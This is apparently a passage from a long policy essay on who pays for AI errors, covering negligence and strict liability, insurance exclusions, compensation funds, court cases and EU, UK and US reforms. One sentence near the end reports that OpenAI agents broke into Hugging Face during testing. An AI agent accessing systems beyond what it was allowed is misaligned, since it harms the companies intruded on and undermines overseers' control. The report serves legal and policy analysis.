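Under strict liability, a victim must prove that the company's conduct caused the harm and that the company could have foreseen harm of that type, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019). Under negligence, the victim must also prove that the company was careless.

The best-known test of carelessness comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who had to decide in 1947 whether the owner of a barge that broke loose and sank should have kept someone aboard. Under his formula, an owner who skips a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars still dispute this definition of negligence.

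In the model, lowering the error rate from 0.2% to 0.1% costs £50,000 and prevents £100,000 of harm, so a company that stays at 0.2% is careless. Going from 0.1% to 0.05% would cost £100,000 and prevent only £50,000 of harm, so Hand's formula doesn't require it. (ALARP, with a disproportion factor of 10, would require about 0.03%.) A court that applied the formula perfectly would therefore demand 0.1%, the same rate a company chooses under full strict liability. But under negligence the victims bear the remaining £100,000 of harm each year, while under strict liability the company pays for it.

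Negligence can also work better than strict liability when some victims never claim. If the company expects to pay for only half the harm it is liable for, it chooses an error rate of about 0.14% under strict liability. Under negligence it would stay at 0.1%, because meeting the standard costs £100,000, while missing it and paying for half the harm would cost at least £141,000. Missing the standard becomes cheaper only if the company expects to pay for less than a quarter of the harm.

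This advantage depends on the court knowing what error rate a careful company would achieve, which is hard to determine for a new technology. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests looking instead at how the system is designed, including whether its safeguards are robust and whether a person supervises it. But a court can easily see that a hospital had no pharmacist checking doses, and is much less likely to notice that the developer could have collected better training data. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court only has to establish that the system caused the harm and how much the harm cost.

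In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does. Suppose a taxi fleet takes all reasonable care and still does £100,000 of harm per million rides. If another million rides would earn £60,000 before damages, the company will offer them under negligence, because a careful company owes nothing. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm and would lose £40,000, so it won't offer them. This matters for AI because doing more with software costs so little. The invented fraud program wrongly flagged a smaller share of honest claimants than the officials did, but it checked 100 times as many people.

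A company that is liable for its AI's errors can make the AI more accurate or stop using it for some tasks. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) cites tests in which Google's AI summaries of search results were wrong about 10% of the time. One summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. If Google had to pay for such mistakes, it could make the summaries more accurate or stop producing them about named people.

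In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For a flaw in the dose checker, that is probably the developer, which can correct every hospital's copy at once. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites research that developers tend to be the cheapest avoiders, especially when a system is highly autonomous or the deployer knows much less about it. But if a hospital dismisses the pharmacist who was catching nine in ten dangerous errors, the hospital could have avoided the extra injuries most cheaply by keeping her. Making the developer pay for all injuries would give the hospital one less reason to do so.

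### Objections to strict liability for AI

A developer that pays for all the harm its system does but earns only part of the benefit may withdraw a system that does more good than harm. Suppose a diagnostic system prevents £5m of harm to patients a year and causes £1m, but earns its developer only £800,000 after other costs. Under strict liability, the developer pays the £1m and loses £200,000 a year. If it withdraws the system, patients are £4m a year worse off.

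Hospitals could avoid this by paying more for the system, or the government could subsidise it. Either seems fairer than leaving injured patients to cover the loss. The objection is stronger where neither will pay, for example because the benefits are spread across many people or will come years later.

Strict liability could also slow the adoption of a safer technology if the old one is held to a weaker rule. Suppose human taxi drivers injure 10 people over some distance and must compensate only the 5 they injured through carelessness. Driverless taxis injure 7 over the same distance, but their operator must compensate all 7, so the safer fleet pays more. Lawmakers could fix this by applying strict liability to both fleets, though human drivers and their insurers would probably object.

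People may also be less careful if they expect compensation. A customer might stop checking the tax program's figures. Courts can reduce a careless customer's damages, which restores most of the reason to check. The worry is weaker for physical injuries, since few cyclists would risk a broken leg for a payment, and many victims of AI errors could have done nothing to prevent the harm. Even under strict liability for catastrophes, Trout would keep the defences that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it afterwards.

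Developers might also object to paying for harm caused by a criminal who tricks a chatbot into helping him. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defence only when the trick is sophisticated, because otherwise a developer could build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

### Why companies pay less than the full harm

Some victims can't trace their loss to an AI system. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write malicious code. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI played a part. A job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software is in much the same position.

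Other victims know what happened but have lost too little to sue. If a faulty program costs a million customers £5 each, the total is £5m, but nobody will hire a lawyer over £5. A class action can combine such claims, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals outside Europe prohibit class actions and send most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. Users can still go to a small claims court.

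A court could correct for missing claims by raising the damages. If one victim in four sues successfully, awarding each winner four times their loss makes the company pay for all the harm. The other victims still get nothing, so this corrects the error rate without compensating most of the people harmed.

Contracts reduce the share further by capping what a developer owes.

| Terms | Most the developer owes | Other provisions |
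|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe (January 2026) | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | No promise of accuracy |
| OpenAI, consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | No fixed cap | Accepts responsibility for foreseeable losses and for breaches of the terms |
| Anthropic, consumers (October 2025) | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Users cover Anthropic's costs from claims over their use |
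| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | The cap doesn't apply to its promise to cover intellectual-property claims |

The European row comes from OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply the same cap as elsewhere to people who use the service for business. The Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*. All the caps apply only as far as the law allows.

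A subscriber outside Europe who pays OpenAI $20 a month can recover at most $240. If wrong advice costs her $24,000, that is a hundredth of her loss. In the model, a company that bears only that share has an error rate ten times higher. Such limits are common in the industry. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reviews the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as of November 2025. All six disclaimed warranties, and none gave any assurance of accuracy, even to paying customers.

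A pedestrian never accepted these terms, so they don't limit her claim, but they can change which company pays it. OpenAI's terms require businesses to cover its costs when a third party sues over their use of the service. Developers do cover business customers against one kind of claim. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, promise to cover customers of its programming interface, with some exceptions, if someone claims that an output infringes intellectual property. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, such promises don't extend to bodily injury or employment discrimination. A hospital is therefore better protected against a copyright claim over its chatbot's output than against a claim from a patient the chatbot injured.

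Low liability does less damage when the victims are customers, because they can cancel. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces add to the pressure of liability when a product hurts its buyers, but do much less when it hurts outsiders. So a cap on what a subscriber can recover is less worrying than leaving a pedestrian's claim with a company that can't pay.

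A company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with £1bn caused a £100bn catastrophe, it could pay only a hundredth of the harm, however strict the law was. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that once the harm is enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. It recommends punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. A court could award these in a smaller case that the company survives, to penalise it for having risked a much larger harm. But this works only if a smaller accident happens first and the court is willing to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that didn't happen.

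### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurance can help victims by paying claims that would bankrupt a company, but it can also make the company less careful. If an insurer pays 90% of every claim for a fixed premium, the company in the model pays for a tenth of the harm and chooses an error rate of about 0.32%. If the premium rises by a pound for every extra pound of expected claims, the company again pays for all the harm and chooses 0.1%.

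Many American insurers have been preparing to drop AI from their ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

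CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its own. Jergler reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers had adopted the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described them as spreading through general and professional liability policies.

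One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed a very broad exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that policies that don't mention AI can also lead to disputes. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover.

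When an insurer excludes AI errors from coverage, a rich company has more reason to be careful because it has to pay its own claims. A small clinic that uses a diagnostic chatbot may go bankrupt before it can compensate an injured patient.

Dedicated AI policies fill some of the gap. CSIS lists limits of up to $25m from Armilla AI and up to $50m from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Even OpenAI reportedly had only about $300m of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. Insurers worry most that a single model's mistake could produce thousands of claims at once, because they rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent.

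### Whether premiums reward lower error rates

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular use, and the policy pays if the system does worse. The insurer therefore has a reason to measure the error rate before it sets a price. But the policy covers errors beyond the agreed rate, so it doesn't necessarily compensate someone harmed by a system that is performing as expected.

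There is little public evidence that premiums for AI cover have lowered anyone's error rate. The closest evidence comes from cyber insurance, where Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details. Insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Those that wanted more thorough checks risked losing customers to less demanding competitors.

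Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable, and credits cautious cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts may be right, because an insurer can easily insist on a login code but has a much harder time checking whether a company has configured a hundred other settings correctly. For AI, this suggests that insurers could get hospitals to keep a human reviewer long before they could price the difference between error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%.

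Driverless cars are a more promising case, because crashes are visible and common enough to count. For most other uses, insurers would need random checks, as a regulator would. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, cited by CSIS, most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Better data wouldn't be enough without liability, because a company that owes victims nothing has no claims from them to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group that insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

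### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Governments can require companies to insure, or set up a fund that pays victims directly. Nuclear power is the main model for compulsory insurance. For AI catastrophes, Trout proposes copying three features of nuclear liability rules: the developer would pay without proof of fault, nobody else would be liable, and its liability would be capped. The developer would have to carry insurance for well above what it could pay from its own assets.

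American nuclear operators also share the cost of a very large accident, which gives each of them a reason to watch the others. Their industry body inspects plants and circulates safety advice. It once got a company's chief executive dismissed after telling the board and the federal regulator about warnings that had been ignored. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, wants a similar arrangement for the largest AI developers, who would have to insure against catastrophes through a specialist insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He would not let a developer meet this requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because that adds no outside scrutiny.

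The cap is the weak point, because the developer doesn't pay for harm above it. Trout argues that a cap far above $200bn probably wouldn't make developers more careful and would only make them less active. But less activity may be what is needed if the remaining risk to the public is too high. CSIS notes that nuclear accidents can happen at about a hundred known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses with no regulator in common.

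The best-known model for a fund is the US programme for vaccine injuries. Congress created it in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market, to compensate injured people without proof of fault. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A similar presumption could help people who can't prove which AI system harmed them.

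A tax on each dose pays for the programme. At first the tax ranged from 6 cents to $4.56 a dose, depending on how much harm each type of vaccine was thought to cause. In 1997 Congress replaced it with a flat 75 cents for each disease a vaccine protects against. A flat tax is simple, but it gives a manufacturer no reason to make a safer product, so the drug regulator has to provide one. An AI fund with a flat levy would have the same flaw, and no equally strong regulator oversees AI.

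A fund could instead charge each company according to its measured error rate. In the model, a levy of £100,000 for every 0.1 percentage points of error would make the company choose 0.1% even if no victim sued. The regulator would have to measure the rate with random checks and estimate the harm per error. A levy seems best suited to frequent, similar losses, such as wrong tax bills. Compulsory insurance suits rare disasters better, because the insurer can investigate a developer before anything goes wrong.

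### Whether compensation makes a higher error rate acceptable

Suppose the tax program sends the stranger a wrong £300 bill, and the company refunds him the next day with £50 for his trouble. He is about as well off as before. If the company does this for everyone it harms, without waiting for them to complain, a 1% error rate looks much more acceptable than when strangers bore the loss.

The payment has to cover the whole loss, though, and arrive before the loss leads to something worse, such as an eviction. The company also has to find the victims who haven't noticed the error.

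Even a person who is fully compensated for an error has not consented to it. Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), distinguished rights that others can take only with the owner's agreement from rights that others can violate if they pay a price set by a court. Guaranteed compensation treats the stranger's time and money as rights of the second kind. That seems reasonable for a £300 bill, but it would be a poor way to treat his freedom or his body. With the bill, asking everyone's permission in advance would be impossible, and the payment makes up for nearly everything he lost.

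When an error kills someone, the relatives need compensation and should get it, but the dead person's objection to the risk still stands. A wrongful arrest is less extreme, but no payment can return two days spent in a cell, and the person may also have lost a job or their neighbours' trust. The limits on these harms should therefore stay the same even if the company promises generous compensation. An eviction falls somewhere between a wrong bill and an arrest, because an agency can pay for a new flat but can't undo the months a child spent away from her school.

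A company could pay everyone it endangers in advance, which would at least reach the person who later dies. At £2m for each death prevented, a yearly risk of 1 in a million comes to £2 a person. But the payment isn't a reason to raise the limit on a cyclist's risk, because she can't return the £2 and avoid the taxis if she would rather have the safer street. Miners and test pilots also accept money for a risk of death, but they can refuse the job.

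If taxpayers fund the compensation, victims are better off, but the company pays for less of the harm and, in the model, chooses a higher error rate. For errors that lead to deaths or arrests, that would mean more victims whom the payments can't fully compensate. The state could still pay victims immediately, provided it later recovers the money from the company.

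## Who pays for AI errors under current law

Under current law, most people harmed by an AI system have to find someone to sue, prove something about software they can't inspect, and hope the law compensates their kind of loss. Very few laws let the state pay victims at once and then recover the money from the company. What victims have to prove depends largely on whether they used the system, were the subject of its output, or were nearby.

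### Users

Customers who lose money have the simplest claims. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund him.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees. He had to show that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted by Schneier). The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt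 had kept a screenshot, which many customers wouldn't have. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

Claims over a death are much harder. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. She argued that the company had designed a product unsafe for children, and the company replied that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and allowed product-liability claims about the app's design, though not about the ideas its characters expressed. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

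The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, including getting around its safeguards and using it without a parent's permission. If a court accepted that defence in full, a family would bear the whole loss whenever a child broke the terms of use. Developers can easily foresee that teenagers will break those terms, so the defence ought to carry little weight against a claim that the safeguards were too weak.

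### People whom an AI system describes

When an AI system describes someone falsely, that person has usually agreed to nothing and may not know about the error. The most detailed judgment on such a case is LG München I (2026), from a regional court in Munich.

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a publishing house. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the summary Google displays above its search results. It began with "yes" and accused the publisher of luring people into subscription traps. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. When the publisher's lawyers complained by email, Google replied that it couldn't deal with complaints sent to that address. The lawyers then used Google's online form. On 24 February, three weeks after their first letter, Google asked for more information.

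On 28 May the court banned most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Under the German rule it applied, the publisher didn't have to prove that Google had been careless. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the AI had written it in its own words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google also had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and reviews by unknown customers weren't enough.

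Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that the chance to check a false statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it, and that the summaries would be far less useful if readers had to check every link. It added that the publisher couldn't sue the linked websites, since they hadn't made the false claims.

The publisher won only part of its case. The court refused to ban the claim that the publisher worked with a debt-collection company, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publisher hadn't shown it was false. The court ordered Google to stop making the banned claims but didn't order it to pay damages. To recover lost sales, the publisher would normally have to prove fault and show which customers the summary had driven away. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It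 Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

A court in Aachen has since followed the Munich reasoning. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. He complained on 28 August, the day he learned of it, but Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also failed. On 24 September the court banned the statements, noting that Google's own AI would have found the error if Google had given it the doctor's objections.

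Some complaints about AI summaries fail. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* describes how surgeons lost a 2025 Frankfurt case because the summary, read as a whole, was not false. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) compares the Munich judgment with one issued in Berlin four days later. There, a perfume company complained that Google's summaries used its brand names to point people to cheaper imitations. The Berlin court found no trademark infringement because the summaries stayed close to the search results and Google wasn't advertising its own perfume.

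American law can be much less favourable to the person an AI describes falsely. In 2023, a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for the company because the journalist hadn't believed the claim, Walters couldn't show any loss, and he hadn't proved that OpenAI was careless. The court noted evidence that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such mistakes. It reasoned that holding the company at fault merely for releasing a system that sometimes errs would amount to strict liability.

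### People whom an AI system judges

A job applicant has no general right to an accurate decision. If hiring software rejects a good candidate at random, she usually has no claim, but she may have one if it rejects people like her more often because of their age, race or disability. To prove that, she needs evidence of how the software treated applicants overall, because she can prove very little with only her own rejection letter. Derek Mobley is suing Workday in California, saying that more than 100 employers turned him down through its software. In 2024 a federal judge allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

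Benefit claimants can appeal against the agency's decision, but an appeal typically corrects the debt without compensating them for the harm it caused. Lawsuits can win compensation, but it can come years too late to keep a family from losing its home. In Michigan, people whose money the state had seized after false fraud findings by MiDAS sued in 2015. The state argued for years that they couldn't claim damages. Michigan's highest court ruled against it in 2022, and the state then agreed to pay $20m. Australia settled the first Robodebt class action in 2020 and agreed to pay another A$475m in 2025, a decade after the scheme began.

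### Bystanders

Britain's law on driverless vehicles comes closest to a system in which the insurer pays first and recovers the money later. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured. An injured cyclist, for example, has to show that the vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

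The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It's much better placed to do this than the cyclist, since it has lawyers, engineers and records of other crashes. If the owner didn't install a safety-critical update, the insurer may be able to refuse the owner's own claim, but it still has to pay the cyclist.

The scheme has limits. The insurer can reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame, and it doesn't have to pay for damage to the vehicle itself. The scheme covers only accidents, so it probably wouldn't help someone whose flat burned because a stalled taxi had blocked a fire engine. And if the insurer can't prove that the manufacturer was responsible, vehicle owners pay through their premiums, which gives the manufacturer less reason to reduce errors.

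*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much harder it can be for a bystander without such a scheme. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American site Electrek, describes the crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

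In August 2025 a Miami jury valued the harm at $129m and found Tesla 33% responsible, making its share about $43m. The jury also awarded $200m in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The other $86m or so of the $129m was the share of the driver, McGee, and Florida law doesn't make Tesla pay it. McGee had settled separately, but few drivers could pay anything close to that sum.

The victims waited more than six years for a verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society. If the limit applied to Tesla's $43m share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243m to about $172m. That would still give Tesla a large incentive to prevent similar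 crashes. But someone with minor injuries would struggle to find a lawyer for a case this long.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim against the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that the EU adopted its rules in 1985 and updated them in 2024. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An AI system already in use by then stays under the old rules, although the directive's introductory text treats a substantial update as a new release.

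Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. She would have to rely on the older national law, or possibly sue the state for the delay.

The directive counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also doesn't treat information itself as a product, which could make it harder for chatbot users to get compensation for harm from bad advice. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective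 product.

A chatbot developer could argue that its wrong medical answer is also just information. The injured user could reply that the fault lies in the system that produced the answer, as it would with a faulty navigation system. Her argument seems stronger, because the directive expressly covers AI systems and a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, generates advice for each user. No court has settled the point under the new rules.

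A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A developer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

Suppose a hospital's dose checker approves ten times the right dose and a patient's kidneys fail. The patient has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect injured her. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury or obviously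 malfunctioned in normal use.

If the case is still too technically complex for her to prove, she may have to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. *Changes on the horizon*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, singles out standalone software and the shift in the burden of proof as important changes.

If the patient wins, the directive doesn't limit how much she can recover, and the developer can't use its terms of service to avoid paying. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or financial loss alone, although other laws may. The stranger with a wrong £300 bill and the rejected job applicant therefore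 get nothing under the directive.

### Whether a low error rate protects a company

Meeting a regulator's standard usually helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it. Under the EU directive, breaking a safety rule creates a presumption against the company, but following the rule doesn't create one in its favour. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. English law is similar. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, the judge treated compliance with official standards as considerable evidence that a product was safe enough, but not as a complete defence.

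American law sometimes goes further. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over medical devices that passed the federal regulator's most demanding review. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, so they don't get this protection. Where compliance blocks claims, the company has little legal reason to do better than the official limit. If the invented medical system had this protection and were allowed one error in 2,000 consultations, the patients harmed by those errors would bear the loss. A regulator that sets such a limit should therefore decide at the same time who compensates them.

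Being safer than a human is an even weaker defence. Under Britain's insurance scheme, the insurer pays however good the vehicle's safety record is. In a negligence case, a surgeon with the lowest death rate in the country is still liable for carelessly leaving a swab inside a patient. In a product liability case, a court is more likely to compare a driverless car with other cars, or with a safer design its maker could have used, than with a human driver.

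CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that a professional could also be negligent for refusing to use AI if a reasonable professional would have used it. For example, a hospital that turns down a dose checker far better than its staff might one day have to justify that decision.

Courts disagree on whether to judge a product by a single error or by its whole record. In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before a screening test was available. The judge held that each infected bag was defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though most bags were safe and nobody could have identified the infected ones. He also rejected the defence that science couldn't have discovered the defect, because the authority already knew that some blood carried the infection.

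In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), by contrast, 312 people sued over metal hip implants that had shed debris into their bodies. The judge asked whether this type of implant was significantly more likely to fail early than the alternatives. The claimants couldn't prove that it was, so they lost, regardless of how badly their own implants had performed.

Suppose the medical system is wrong once in 4,000 consultations, half its permitted rate, and 1 in 1,000 of its errors is fatal. With 20 million consultations a year, it gives 5,000 wrong answers, and about five people die from them. All five families can recover damages if a court reasons as in the blood case, but they may all lose if it reasons as in the hip case, because the system is better than its competitors.

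Software fits neither case neatly. Every copy is identical, so a wrong answer isn't like a contaminated bag in a clean batch. But the patient never got to weigh the design against the alternatives, and she experiences the error as a single failure. The blood case seems the better model for serious injuries, because the developer knows the software's error rate in advance and can include the cost of errors in the price. The hip case is more persuasive for a system that can only slow a disease, because some patients will get worse whatever it does.

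A product's poor record can also help victims. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's top court held that when a group of pacemakers has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court can treat every pacemaker in the group as defective without proof that the particular one has a fault. Patients could therefore recover the cost of replacing a pacemaker that hadn't failed. The same reasoning might help users of an AI model with a proven flaw, although software is much easier to replace than a pacemaker.

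The disagreement is clearest over false statements about people. Security Management reports that Google responded to the Munich judgment by saying the "overwhelming majority" of its AI Overviews are accurate. That may be true, but it does not answer the publisher, whom one summary had accused of fraud. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI's general efforts to reduce errors counted in its favour because the plaintiff had to prove carelessness.

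The German approach doesn't require an error rate of zero. Schneier calculates that a 10% error rate over more than 5 trillion searches a year would mean about 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That assumes every search produces a summary, but the true number must still be very large. The Munich court suggested that Google's duty to check a statement might begin only when someone reports it, and Google had ignored reports in both the Munich and Aachen cases. The rulings therefore push companies to correct reported errors quickly more than to reduce errors overall. They give little protection to people who never find out what an AI system tells others about them.

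### The dispute over new liability rules in Europe

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have covered claims based on fault, including some that the product liability rules leave out, such as discrimination. Victims would still have had to prove that a company was careless, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output.

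On 22 October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president split over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted a new law to also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, for the centre-right, said that Europe needs less regulation and already has a complete set of rules in the AI Act.

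The AI Act doesn't support Kokalari's argument against a new law. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* points out that the Act doesn't cover private claims for compensation, and the Munich court found that it only allowed the publisher to complain to a regulator. A better argument against a new law is that the product directive has barely begun, so nobody yet knows how large the remaining gaps are. A second set of rules would also add legal costs for small companies.

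The product directive leaves at least one clear gap, because it doesn't cover a system that its developer never released or a business's financial losses. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, says several members of the European Parliament think neither people nor businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In summer 2026, according to Stanciuc, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an unreleased agent did the same to a European company, that company would have to rely on national law and probably prove carelessness. A narrow law on harm from testing would close this gap without reopening other liability rules.

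### Proposals in Britain

According to CMS, English law usually leaves losses with the victim unless someone was negligent or had promised a result. The main exception is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. The Act clearly covers AI built into a physical object, such as a car, but it is unclear whether it covers standalone software. A patient injured by a dose checker that the hospital downloaded may therefore have to prove negligence, while one injured by the same program inside an infusion pump does not, a difference that seems hard to justify.

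The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposes in *Product liability* to define products to include software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them. Courts could presume a defect where the evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, and victims could claim for destroyed data. The time limit for claims over harm that takes years to appear would rise to 25 years. Existing defences would stay, with updates for digital products.

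The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) argues that clear rules would protect consumers and third parties and would also help insurers price new technology. Freshfields warned the Commission that "overly dramatic, pro-claimant reforms" would burden businesses and discourage investment in Britain. That objection is weaker when applied to including software, since companies that sell in the EU will face a similar rule there anyway. The presumption of defect is a greater concern because it could make a company pay for an injury its product didn't cause. A court can limit that danger by requiring real evidence that a defect is likely before applying the presumption.

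The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so people injured in the meantime will have to use the existing rules.

### Proposals in the United States

American victims mostly depend on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, which rules out a version of Air Canada's argument. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm or that no one was careless. Another California law lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its safety rules for at least $1,000 per violation.

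Industry groups and their allies want a single national rule. They argue that following 50 states' requirements is expensive, especially for new companies. Opponents reply that overriding the states before Congress has passed adequate protections would leave victims with less than they have now. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal those laws, so the task force has to persuade judges to block them.

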